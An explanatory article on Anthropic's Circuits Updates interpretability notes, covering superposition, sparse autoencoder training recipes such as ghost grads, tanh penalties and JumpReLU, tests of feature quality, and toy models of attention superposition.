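# Anthropic's Circuits Updates: informal progress reports on interpretability research

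## What are the Circuits Updates, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Circuits Updates are a series of short, informal research notes by the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. The team has published them since May 2023 on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which also hosts its full-length papers. At least twenty issues had appeared by October 2026.

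Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. A language model learns its behavior from data, so nobody writes down the rules it follows, and training produces billions of numbers with no explanation. The team's branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

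Safety motivates the research. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn listed what they would most like to find inside a model, including mechanisms for planning, for tracking a user's emotional state and for deliberate lying. For most of the series, the team aimed for a complete account of how a model computes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that the team had since shifted toward work with nearer-term uses in safety.

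### How the team writes the notes

The issues open with the same short notice. In it, the team explains that some items are early looks at work it expects to publish, and others are minor points that will probably never become a paper. The team asks readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. Anthropic repeats the notice on its main website, for instance in its announcement of *Circuits Updates June 2024* (2024).

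A later issue may reverse advice given in an earlier one. In the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team recommended ghost grads, a technique for reviving autoencoder units that have stopped activating. The February issue reported a bug in the team's code and doubts about whether the technique helped on larger models. By the April issue, the team had stopped using it. A note on the January page now refers readers to the March issue. It is therefore worth checking the next two or three issues before citing one.

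Researchers sign each item by name, and from mid-2024 many items also credit an editor. The group was small when the series began. In April 2024 Anthropic counted 17 people on the team and estimated that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions.

An issue can contain several kinds of writing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) has eight research notes, one of them a single paragraph, followed by a digest of comments on the team's older papers and a long review of work by other groups. The review includes studies of a model trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board. The January 2024 issue adds the team's priorities and a list of open problems, which Anthropic offered as off-the-cuff answers. One problem was to build a small model that demonstrably stores its information without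 superposition (explained below), which would give the team's main hypothesis a competitor. The April 2024 issue also has job openings and an essay by Tom Henighan arguing that a wrong theory can still lead to correct results. His example is caloric, the imaginary substance that scientists once used to explain heat.

The later issues contain much less, and most of those from August 2025 onward have a single item. The August 2025 issue covers how a persona changes the model's answer, the September issue covers in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt), and the November issue covers multiple-choice questions with harmful content. The May 2026 issue is about predicting which features will steer a model's behavior. The June and October 2026 issues each contain only a summary of one project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the company's research fellowship. The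 researchers published longer write-ups of both projects separately.

### Neurons, features and superposition

The notes assume a fair amount of vocabulary, most of which goes back to one practical difficulty.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token position has a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads add information from other positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons and work on each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function to produce a number called its activation. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

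Many neurons in such a network respond to unrelated things, so the natural way to study it, checking which inputs activate each neuron, often fails. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Anthropic's team therefore looks for features instead. A feature is a property or concept that the network represents. In an eight-layer model, for example, Anthropic found features for Hebrew, email spam and violence. The team assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single neuron. This assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. However, Anthropic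 conceded in the first issue that it had no satisfying account of what a feature is.

A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, and a model of human language presumably needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. A neuron would then be polysemantic because it is a single axis of the space, and the directions of several features lie partly along it.

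A small case shows how this can work. Take three features and only two dimensions, and spread the three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−½, √3/2)
- d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

We read a feature off an activation vector by taking the vector's dot product with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. Any two of these directions have a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference, and both are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero. This leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths, so in this case two dimensions represent three features without error.

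Errors arise when features are active at the same time. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU leaves the right two features active, but at half their true strength. If the second feature has a strength of only 0.4, its reading is −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel out and every reading is zero.

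So the arrangement is worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. If each of the three is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active at once about 0.7% of the time. If each is active 50% of the time, this happens half the time.

Superposition causes less interference between features when there are more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, as Anthropic's March 2024 issue mentions in reviewing another group's proofs about computation in superposition. With 10,000 dimensions the overlap is around 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the example.

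The team set out the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), for which it trained very small networks on artificial data with known features. When the features were sparse, the networks represented more of them than they had neurons. The directions often formed regular geometric shapes, which varied with how sparse the features were. These results don't establish that large models do the same, and not everyone accepts that they do. Cammarata now argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, including the cat-and-car neuron.

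### Dictionary learning

If superposition is real, researchers see only the mixed activations and have to work back to the features. Dictionary learning is a family of methods for doing this. In the notation of Anthropic's first issue, these methods look for a factorization A = SD, where A is a table of recorded activations with one row for each token. D is the dictionary, a long list of directions. S gives the amount of each direction in each row of A, and nearly all of its entries should be zero.

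The team mostly does this with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that it trains on the activations of the model under study. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a list f of feature activations, usually much longer than x itself. The second, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation x̂ as a sum of dictionary directions, which are the columns of W_d. The W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts, and in the basic version they have to make this quantity small:

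‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes large feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers measure sparsity with L0, the average number of features active at once, so a lower L0 means a sparser result. Much of the Updates' reporting on SAEs is about problems with this training.

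In the example with three directions, an SAE's input would be only points in a plane. If one feature is active at a time, those points fall on three rays from the origin, and an SAE with three hidden units can place one dictionary direction along each ray. The learned directions come without labels, so a researcher interprets a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly and guessing what they share.

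*Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) was the team's first major result with this method. An SAE extracted a large number of interpretable features from the neurons of a one-layer transformer, many of them tied to simple situations such as one particular token. The approach did not scale smoothly. Anthropic recalled in February 2024 that most features in very wide autoencoders fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning, yet took up most of the capacity.

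### Circuits and attention heads

A circuit is a set of features or components and the connections through which they produce a behavior. A list of features alone describes what a network represents but doesn't explain how one feature leads to the next.

Attention heads were the first parts the team analyzed in this way. Elhage and colleagues split each head into two circuits. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit (for output and value) determines what it copies from them. In a one-layer model, the two circuits together produce rules called skip-trigrams, which have the form [A] … [B] → [C]. For instance, if "keep" occurred earlier and the present token is "in", a head can attend to "keep" and make "mind" more likely to come next.

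The split also limits what a single head can do. After "keep", the token "at" should lead to "bay". But the OV circuit receives no information about which token the head is attending from, so a single head that handles both phrases will also raise the odds of "keep in bay". In the first issue, Anthropic suggested that models avoid this problem by spreading such rules over several heads, much as they spread features over neurons, and called this attention superposition.

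MLP layers were harder, and the team eventually replaced them. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), the team replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a version called the cross-layer transcoder, which let them draw a graph of the steps behind a single answer.

### The issues in order

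The dates below, except the last, come from RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed. Major papers are in italics between the issues. Three issues came out a month after the month in their names.

| Published | Issue or paper | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 14, 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Superposition in very small networks |
| May 24, 2023 | May 2023 | Plans for dictionary learning; superposition in weights and attention heads |
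| July 18, 2023 | July 2023 | Memorization in a toy model; safety-relevant features to look for; a second look at attention superposition |
| Oct 4, 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | SAE features in a one-layer transformer |
| Jan 23, 2024 | January 2024 | Features in larger models; ghost grads; open problems |
| Feb 23, 2024 | February 2024 | Dying features; an alternative to the L1 penalty |
| Mar 21, 2024 | March 2024 | Finding circuits with features; corrections on SAE training |
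| Apr 26, 2024 | April 2024 | Scaling laws and a new training recipe for SAEs |
| May 21, 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| June 28, 2024 | June 2024 | Two SAE variants, TopK and gated |
| July 31, 2024 | July 2024 | Five hurdles for the field; linear representations; feature sensitivity |
| Sept 6, 2024 | August 2024 | Tests of how interpretable features are; features that a model explains itself |
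| Oct 1, 2024 | September 2024 | Successor heads, a type of attention head; oversampling of SAE training data |
| Jan 27, 2025 | January 2025 | Optimization techniques for dictionary learning |
| Mar 27, 2025 | *Circuit Tracing*; *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Step-by-step computation behind single answers; the method applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Apr 29, 2025 | April 2025 | Jailbreaks; dense features; getting started in interpretability |
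| July 25, 2025 | July 2025 | *A Mathematical Framework* restated in terms of features; uses in biology |
| Aug 28, 2025 | August 2025 | Effect of a persona on the model's answer |
| Sept 29, 2025 | September 2025 | Features and in-context learning |
| Oct 24, 2025 | October 2025 | Visual features in pictures made of code or text characters; dictionary initialization |
| Nov 26, 2025 | November 2025 | "Harm pressure" in multiple-choice questions |
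| June 1, 2026 | May 2026 | Predicting which features steer behavior |
| June 30, 2026 | June 2026 | SAEs trained on averages over a whole conversational turn |
| July 6, 2026 | *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | A small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with |
| October 2026 | October 2026 | The J++ lens, an improved tool for reading a model's intermediate layers |

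The updates have come out monthly only during some periods, although Anthropic called them "monthly updates" in September 2025. No issue appeared between July 2023 and January 2024, during which the team published *Towards Monosemanticity*, and there was another gap from November 2025 to June 2026.

The same site also has separate preliminary notes, which are easy to confuse with the Updates because they are also tentative. Each note has its own title and page and covers one subject at greater length. The best known, from October 2024, introduced crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that finds features shared across several layers or across different models. Two others, from December 2024 and February 2025, are about model diffing, which means comparing two models to see how their features differ.

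## What did the Updates report about training sparse autoencoders?

When the series began in May 2023, the team had not yet settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Older dictionary learning algorithms search for the best combination of directions separately for each input, and they train reliably. But they may be too powerful, because a transformer layer can hardly run a long search over its own activations, and so the model probably doesn't use directions that only such a search can detect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later described this as Anthropic's reason for choosing SAEs, whose encoder does no such search. In the first issue, Anthropic judged that SAEs suited its purpose better but were more fragile and more sensitive to their training settings.

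The researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary in advance. A dictionary that is too small misses features, and one that is too large may split a single feature into several. Anthropic suggested choosing the size that gives the shortest description of the data. In the factorization A = SD, a larger dictionary D takes more information to write down, but it allows a sparser S, which takes less information. The team estimated the total by sorting the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins and counting more information for rarer values.

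To test this, the team generated sparse vectors with a known number of features and randomly projected them into 32 dimensions. It then ran dictionary learning with many dictionary sizes and penalties, and plotted reconstruction error against total information. The best trade-offs came from dictionaries with exactly as many entries as there were true features, and the curve of solutions "bounced" at that point.

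A bounce in real data would have been good evidence that a model has a definite set of features. In January 2024 Anthropic reported that it had looked for a comparable sign in small networks that classify handwritten digits and had not found one. Google DeepMind saw a sharp transition at the true number of features in a toy model, but never saw one as clean in a language model.

### Dead features and ghost grads

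The L1 penalty pushes a feature's activation down whenever the feature fires. Once the feature stops firing, the ReLU outputs zero and passes back no gradient (the signal used to update the weights), so the feature stays dead. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team periodically gave dead features new weights, a method called resampling. This was not enough for very large SAEs, which Anthropic said could easily end up with more than half their features dead.

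In the January 2024 issue, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed ghost grads instead. The method adds a term to the training loss as follows:

1. Run the SAE as usual and record the residual, x − x̂, which is the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run it again using only the dead features, meaning those that have not fired for 2 million tokens. Replace their ReLU with an exponential function, which is always positive and always has a gradient.
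3. Scale the output of the dead features to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between this output and the residual, rescale it to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

This turns the dead features toward whatever the live ones miss. Since their scaled output is always shorter than the residual, training also tends to push their activations up until they fire without help. Anthropic found that few features stayed dead, and often none did. The resulting SAEs did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the compute, but that could still be worthwhile if the alternative was an SAE twice the size with half its features dead.

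The bug that Tom Conerly reported a month later marked every feature as dead for the first part of training, so the code applied ghost grads to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost grads had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in first tests on larger ones, and Anthropic did not really understand when or why they worked.

By March, after other changes and bug fixes, Anthropic no longer saw a meaningful benefit from ghost grads, or from two tips in the February issue, pruning and setting beta1 to zero. (Beta1 is a setting of Adam, a standard optimizer, that controls how much of the previous updates carries over into the next one.)

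Google DeepMind also tested these ideas, in a progress report modeled on the Updates. Ghost grads did worse than resampling in its experiments. Senthooran Rajamanoharan analyzed the gradients and found a likely reason. The method gave each dead feature a larger update when an SAE had fewer of them, so a single dead feature in a wide SAE could receive an update orders of magnitude larger than if many others were dead. Multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of dead features fixed this and made ghost grads about as good as resampling, on models ranging from a one-layer model to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

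The fix may also explain why Anthropic's bug had helped. Treating all features as dead weakens the training signal to each one, and Google DeepMind found that this brought no further gain once the loss was rescaled. Google DeepMind still saw no compelling reason to give up resampling.

Google DeepMind found little benefit in the other February ideas. Letting dictionary directions be shorter than length 1 had no visible effect. Removing the pre-encoder bias, a fixed vector that the SAE subtracts from its input, made results slightly worse or left them unchanged. Setting beta1 to 0 did sometimes help, so the team adopted it.

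One item in the February issue, about the nearly dead features in *Towards Monosemanticity*, has held up better. Neel Nanda had reported in his *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* that about 60% of his SAE's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. The shared direction seemed like it might be meaningful.

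Anthropic traced the shared direction to a few neurons that are weakly active on almost all text. After the SAE subtracts its pre-encoder bias, these neurons supply a nearly constant input, so a weight on them works like an extra negative bias. When training pushes a feature toward inactivity, it changes those weights as well as the bias. If the feature never learned a useful direction, its weights change little in other ways. In this explanation, the shared direction is a by-product of the L1 penalty killing features early.

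### Shrinkage and the tanh penalty

The L1 penalty also distorts the features that survive. Suppose that a feature is present with strength *a*, and the SAE gives it an activation *f*. If the feature's direction has length 1 and nothing else is active, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

This is smallest where its derivative, −2(a − f) + λ, is zero, which gives f = a − λ/2. With a = 10 and λ = 5, f = 7.5. The loss is 50 at the correct value of 10 but only 43.75 at 7.5, so training produces the wrong value. Every active feature is reduced by the same 2.5. A feature with a true strength of 3 comes out at 0.5, and one with a strength of 2 comes out at 0.

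Anthropic suspected that this shrinkage was partly why its SAEs recovered less of the model's loss than it had hoped. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It is 100% if the model predicts as well as before, and 0% if it predicts as badly as it does with the activations set to zero. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, the model's loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06 with the reconstruction and to over 10 with zeros, so the SAE recovered around 97.5%.

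The February 2024 issue described an attempt to avoid shrinkage by replacing λf with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off. For a feature on the edge of activating, the penalty's slope is A, so it pushes the feature toward zero just as an L1 penalty would. For a strongly active feature the slope is almost zero, so shrinking the feature gains almost nothing. In the example above, with A = 5 and B = 1, the best value of *f* is almost exactly 10.

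Anthropic found that this improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, the usual measures, often by a wide margin. However, the features were much harder to interpret. Many more of them fired very often, and the most frequent fired on over 10% of inputs. The team tried a wide range of values for A and B and several changes to the architecture, but none got rid of these dense features.

One theory was that the L1 penalty's pressure on strong activations is useful in itself. If only the total pressure mattered, a large enough tanh penalty should have removed the dense features, but it did not, and the team set the idea aside.

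Anthropic tested the tanh penalty again six months later, in an August 2024 comparison of several kinds of SAE. This time, the SAE with the penalty had no more dense features than the others, and its features were about as interpretable. The team's best guess was that its new training recipe from April had solved the problem, but it ran no experiments to find out which part of the recipe was responsible.

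### The April 2024 recipe and *Scaling Monosemanticity*

The April recipe kept the L1 penalty but changed what it applied to. The loss, averaged over the data, became

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖W_d,i‖

where ‖W_d,i‖ is the length of feature *i*'s direction in the decoder. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had fixed all these lengths at 1. Without some such rule, training could lower the penalty for free. An activation of 10 along a direction of length 1 contributes exactly as much to the reconstruction as an activation of 1 along a direction of length 10, but the plain L1 penalty would be ten times smaller. Multiplying by the length makes the two cases cost the same, so the directions can have any length. Anthropic believed that this was the most important of its changes.

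The encoder's weight matrix starts as the transpose of the decoder's. The penalty λ rises from zero over the first 5% of training, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%. The team also rescales the data so that a given λ has the same effect in models of different sizes.

With this setup, under 1% of features were dead at the end of training (they had not fired in 10 million samples), so the team no longer needed resampling either. The team trained SAEs with up to several million features without trouble, whereas the older setup often produced dead or nearly identical features at large sizes.

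The update reported an L0 of about 33 and a recovered loss of 90.4% for an SAE with 131,072 features, trained with λ = 5 on the residual stream of a four-layer model. The team warned that L0 can be an unstable metric. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many features changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

The same issue includes a study of how best to use a given amount of compute to train an SAE. The compute required grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so training more features with the same compute means training for fewer steps. Anthropic varied both on the four-layer model and looked for the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Researchers can then extrapolate the trend from small runs to choose settings for a large one, as they already do for language models. The team cautioned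 that a lower loss does not always mean more useful features, and that the link between the two could disappear at sufficient scale.

The team reported the expensive run in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published less than a month later, which applied this approach to Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known feature it found represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic later mentioned that the largest SAE had 34 million features, well beyond the sizes the April note covered. In July 2024, Chris Olah put the number of features the team had resolved at 13 million. This suggests that most of the 34 million were dead or useless, and that the April figure of under 1% did not hold at this size.

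### Are the features any good?

Anthropic acknowledged in April that it had worked only on lowering the loss, although the loss is not what the team ultimately cares about. In the next few issues, the team tried to measure SAE quality more directly, partly because other groups were proposing new kinds of SAE that scored better but might not be better in practice.

The June 2024 issue reported tests of two of these. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. It has no sparsity penalty, so nothing shrinks the activations it keeps. A gated SAE determines which features are active separately from how strong they are, and applies the penalty only to the first step. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis of Circuits Updates June 2024*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, both gave better reconstructions than a standard SAE at similar sparsity. Their features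 were about as interpretable as a standard SAE's, judging by human ratings and an automated test.

A feature can be easy to interpret and still be a poor detector of its concept. In July 2024 Anthropic distinguished specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature fires, from sensitivity, the chance that the feature fires when the concept is present. Researchers usually check specificity, which they do by reading passages on which the feature is active. Sensitivity is harder to check because they must first find a fair sample of passages that contain the concept.

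The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of four concepts highlighted in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to yield enough data. The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not fire, even on passages that Claude rated 9 or 10 out of 10. For example, the brain science feature did not fire on any token of one such passage about proteins that inhibit the growth of nerve fibers in the central nervous system.

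Other features partly filled the gaps. One fired near the word "brain", often where the main feature did not. Anthropic concluded that a group of features may represent a broad topic together, but even then it could not account for all the clear instances. The short labels that papers give to features are therefore incomplete. The label "brain science" describes what passages have in common when the feature fires, but gives little information about how often the model deals with brain science when the feature doesn't fire.

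In August the team introduced two automated tests. For the contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or the taste of coffee. The researchers take a feature that activates on only one of the sentences, show Claude other examples of text that activates it, and ask which of the two sentences activated the feature. In the sort test, Claude sees the strongest examples for two features and decides which feature a new example belongs to. Random guessing would score 50% on either test.

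Anthropic used these tests to compare six kinds of SAE on a medium-sized model. The newer designs all beat the standard one, but the tests could not reliably distinguish them from each other, so the team suggested choosing among them by ease of use and how well they scale. The results are not fully independent of the loss, because the team had tried many metrics and kept those that improved as the loss went down, assuming that a lower loss meant better features.

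### The January 2025 recipe

The next recipe combined the tanh penalty with JumpReLU, an activation function from work by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature learns its own threshold, so the SAE can ignore weak interference without reducing strong activations. The sparsity term is now

λ Σ tanh(4 fᵢ ‖W_d,i‖)

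When a feature's direction has length 1, the tanh is 0.999 at an activation of 1 and practically the same at an activation of 10. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features, as L0 does.

To keep features from becoming permanently inactive, Anthropic added a very small penalty on features that are not firing, which gives them a gradient they would not get through a ReLU. It also set the encoder's biases so that roughly 10,000 features fire on each input at the start of training. The sparsity penalty increased throughout training, whereas in April it had reached its full value after the first 5%. The team had not tested every choice separately and offered the recipe to other groups as a starting point.

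At first hardly anyone used Anthropic's method for training JumpReLU SAEs, according to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Researchers tended to avoid JumpReLU because the original training method was slow. It needed about 2 billion tokens, and changing the sparsity penalty seemed to have no effect for roughly the first billion. Anthropic's version responded normally to the penalty, needed far less data and worked on toy models. On a small Gemma model, it beat a popular variant of TopK at probing tasks when L0 was high. The method is now part of SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs.

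### Changing the data and the starting point

Other notes changed the SAE's inputs rather than its loss. Even the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had few features specific to biological weapons. In September 2024 Anthropic reported adding synthetic text about them to the SAE's training data. Before this, the most relevant features concerned materials for bombs and recreational drugs. Afterwards, the most useful feature for recognizing harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens. Finding a complete set of features might take more compute than training the language model itself, so oversampling text on the topics that matter most for safety is a way to get more detailed features for those topics.

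In October 2025 Anthropic changed the starting weights. The team set each dictionary direction to a real activation vector, minus the average, blended with some random noise, instead of choosing the direction at random. The features then start out in regions where activations occur. On the team's largest test, an SAE with 524,000 features, this cut L0 by about 17% and the reconstruction error by about 4%. The gains for crosscoders were much smaller. After publication the team credited Peigné, who had proposed a similar method earlier.

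The most recent of these notes, from June 2026, addresses the volume of an SAE's output. An ordinary SAE produces a separate list of features for every token, many of them about syntax or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages.

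*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that the same chat data contained 266 million tokens but only about 1.58 million turns, or around 170 tokens per turn. With 128 active features per input, an ordinary SAE produces over 21,000 feature activations for a turn of average length, while a turn-averaged SAE produces 128.

The turn-averaged SAE's features also tend to be more abstract than an ordinary SAE's. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

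Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare turn-averaged features with ordinary ones. Using only a turn's features, it identified the turn from a set of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often indicate specific words. But when asked which features described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time.

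## Where did the Updates find the theory of features and superposition wanting?

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features for any data it receives, so even a well-trained one doesn't prove that the model stores its knowledge as features in superposition. Anthropic acknowledged in the first issue that dictionary learning had suggested simple hypotheses about real networks, but might be only a convenient lens that shows some features and obscures others. Several later notes examine the theory itself, mostly in models small enough to analyze in full.

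### Attention superposition

For the May 2023 issue, the team trained one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams, all beginning with the same token, occurred more often than chance would predict. For example, if two of them are [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5], then after 0 has occurred, 4 is likely to follow 1 and 5 is likely to follow 2. As in the "keep in bay" example, a single head that attends to 0 would raise the odds of both 4 and 5 after either token.

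When there were more skip-trigrams of this kind than heads, the trained models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. Anthropic interpreted this as superposition and warned that studying a single head in isolation could mislead researchers.

At that point the team did not know what algorithm the model was using. Two months later, Tom Conerly, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah worked it out for a simpler model and found that two heads are enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams, with no loss at all:

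- Head 0 attends to the present token and predicts whatever would complete the skip-trigram, which is 4 after 1 and 5 after 2.
- Head 1 attends to 0 if it occurred earlier, and then adds nothing. If 0 did not occur, head 1 attends to the present token and subtracts exactly what head 0 added.

Say that head 0 adds 10 to the score of the token it predicts:

| Did 0 occur earlier? | Present token | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
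|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | +10 for 4 | nothing | +10 for 4 |
| Yes | 2 | +10 for 5 | nothing | +10 for 5 |
| No | 1 | +10 for 4 | −10 for 4 | 0 |
| No | 2 | +10 for 5 | −10 for 5 | 0 |

A total of zero makes all tokens equally likely, which is correct for random data. Head 0 is a lookup table from the current token to the next one, so a hundred more skip-trigrams would not require a third head. The model therefore did not lack heads in the way the team had thought, and Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best name for the example. Trained models were also less tidy than this scheme, and each head handled a subset of the skip-trigrams.

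Polysemanticity in neurons can similarly be confused with superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron or head, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it. The post gives three others. The features could be at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons, the network could represent them nonlinearly, or it could build its representations by composition, without features.

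The team returned to attention in January 2024 with a different toy model. They generated five "true" heads with sparse attention patterns and sparse OV circuits, and applied all five to random residual streams to produce target outputs. They trained a second model to match these outputs with only two heads. It could learn only a 2×5 matrix, which mixed the five attention patterns into two and the five OV circuits into two.

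Each true head corresponds to one column of the matrix, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane. If mᵢ is the column for head *i*, the output of the two-head model, before a final ReLU, works out to

Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ · mⱼ) Aᵢ X Vⱼ

where Aᵢ is the attention pattern of head *i*, X is the residual stream and Vⱼ is the OV circuit of head *j*. The terms with i = j are the ones the model needs. The rest pair one head's attention pattern with another head's OV circuit, and their size depends on the dot product of two columns, just as interference between features depends on the dot product of their directions.

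Anthropic reported that the five points formed a pattern strikingly similar to those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The signs of superposition tended to disappear when the OV circuits were dense, presumably because each wrong pairing then corrupts more of the output.

This shows that heads can share work in superposition, but much of the conclusion was built into the design, which started with five true heads and allowed only linear mixtures of them. The geometry is also weaker evidence than it seemed in 2022. In the first issue, the team found that the regular shapes depend on how long the model trains and on how many features compete for space, including features the model does not end up representing. The team could not explain why those should matter.

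### Are the features real?

In January 2024 the team also reported on networks it had trained to classify handwritten digits. A network with no hidden layer is easy to understand, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. But with even one hidden layer, the neurons look inscrutable, and the team knew of no mechanistic account of how such a network works.

The team tried several dictionary learning algorithms on networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Many of the features were readable. Each tended to match one way of drawing a particular digit, and a feature for 0 also raised the probability of the answer 0. This fit the theory of superposition, because an image shows only one digit, so templates for different digits are rarely active together and interfere little. The team had also thought it might find features for parts of digits, such as edges and loops, but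 saw none.

However, the templates might have been nothing more than clusters of similar images. There was no sign of a correct number of features. To reconstruct the activations well, the team needed either about as many features as images or many features active on each image. The best evidence that the features were real was their effect on the answer. In language models too, Anthropic kept finding interpretable features without evidence that they were the true ones. It left open whether features are really there or are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction."

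In April 2024, Jack Lindsey tested whether a four-layer transformer uses the features an SAE finds in it. He set one feature at a time to zero, or doubled it, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. He compared this with the effect of other changes of the same size to the activations. In these preliminary results, features influenced the model more than chance would suggest. So the model does use these directions, although another set of directions might describe its computation better.

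The theory also survived one apparent counterexample. For an earlier paper, the team had trained a toy model on datasets of different sizes. The model memorized datasets of up to about 1,000 examples and learned general features from those with more than about 10,000. Between those sizes, the team could not tell what the model was doing, and it seemed possible that it was not using linear features in superposition at all.

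In July 2023 Anthropic attributed this to a failure of training. The model had very few dimensions, which made good solutions hard to find. After trying various learning rates, the team found that memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, after which general features did better. As the dataset approached that size, the model gradually moved from memorizing single examples to memorizing clusters of related ones. The team concluded that linear features in superposition could fully explain the model.

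### Neurons that encode by magnitude

Brian Chen and Olah described in January 2024 how training models to have sparse activations can backfire when the goal is to reduce superposition and make neurons easier to read.

Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer model while encouraging sparse activations, and found a neuron that responded to three unrelated things, including the "'s" in "it's" and the "of" in "many of". No other active neuron distinguished the cases, but the model still made reasonable predictions for each by combining the neuron's output with information already in the residual stream.

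The researchers then removed that information by replacing the residual stream with the output of the MLP layer, which severely damaged the model's performance. Even when only one neuron fired at a time, some neurons had more than one meaning. One fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy". When it fired weakly, the model predicted words such as "was" and "said", and when it fired strongly, the model predicted "acy".

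Anthropic gave a small example of how a single number *x* can represent three features, A, B and C, if only one is present at a time. The network sets x = 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and its output layer computes softmax(x, 3x − 3, 5x − 8). Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results.

| x | Scores for A, B, C | Probabilities |
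|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, −3 | 72%, 27%, 1% |
| 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 21%, 58%, 21% |
| 3 | 3, 6, 7 | 1%, 27%, 72% |

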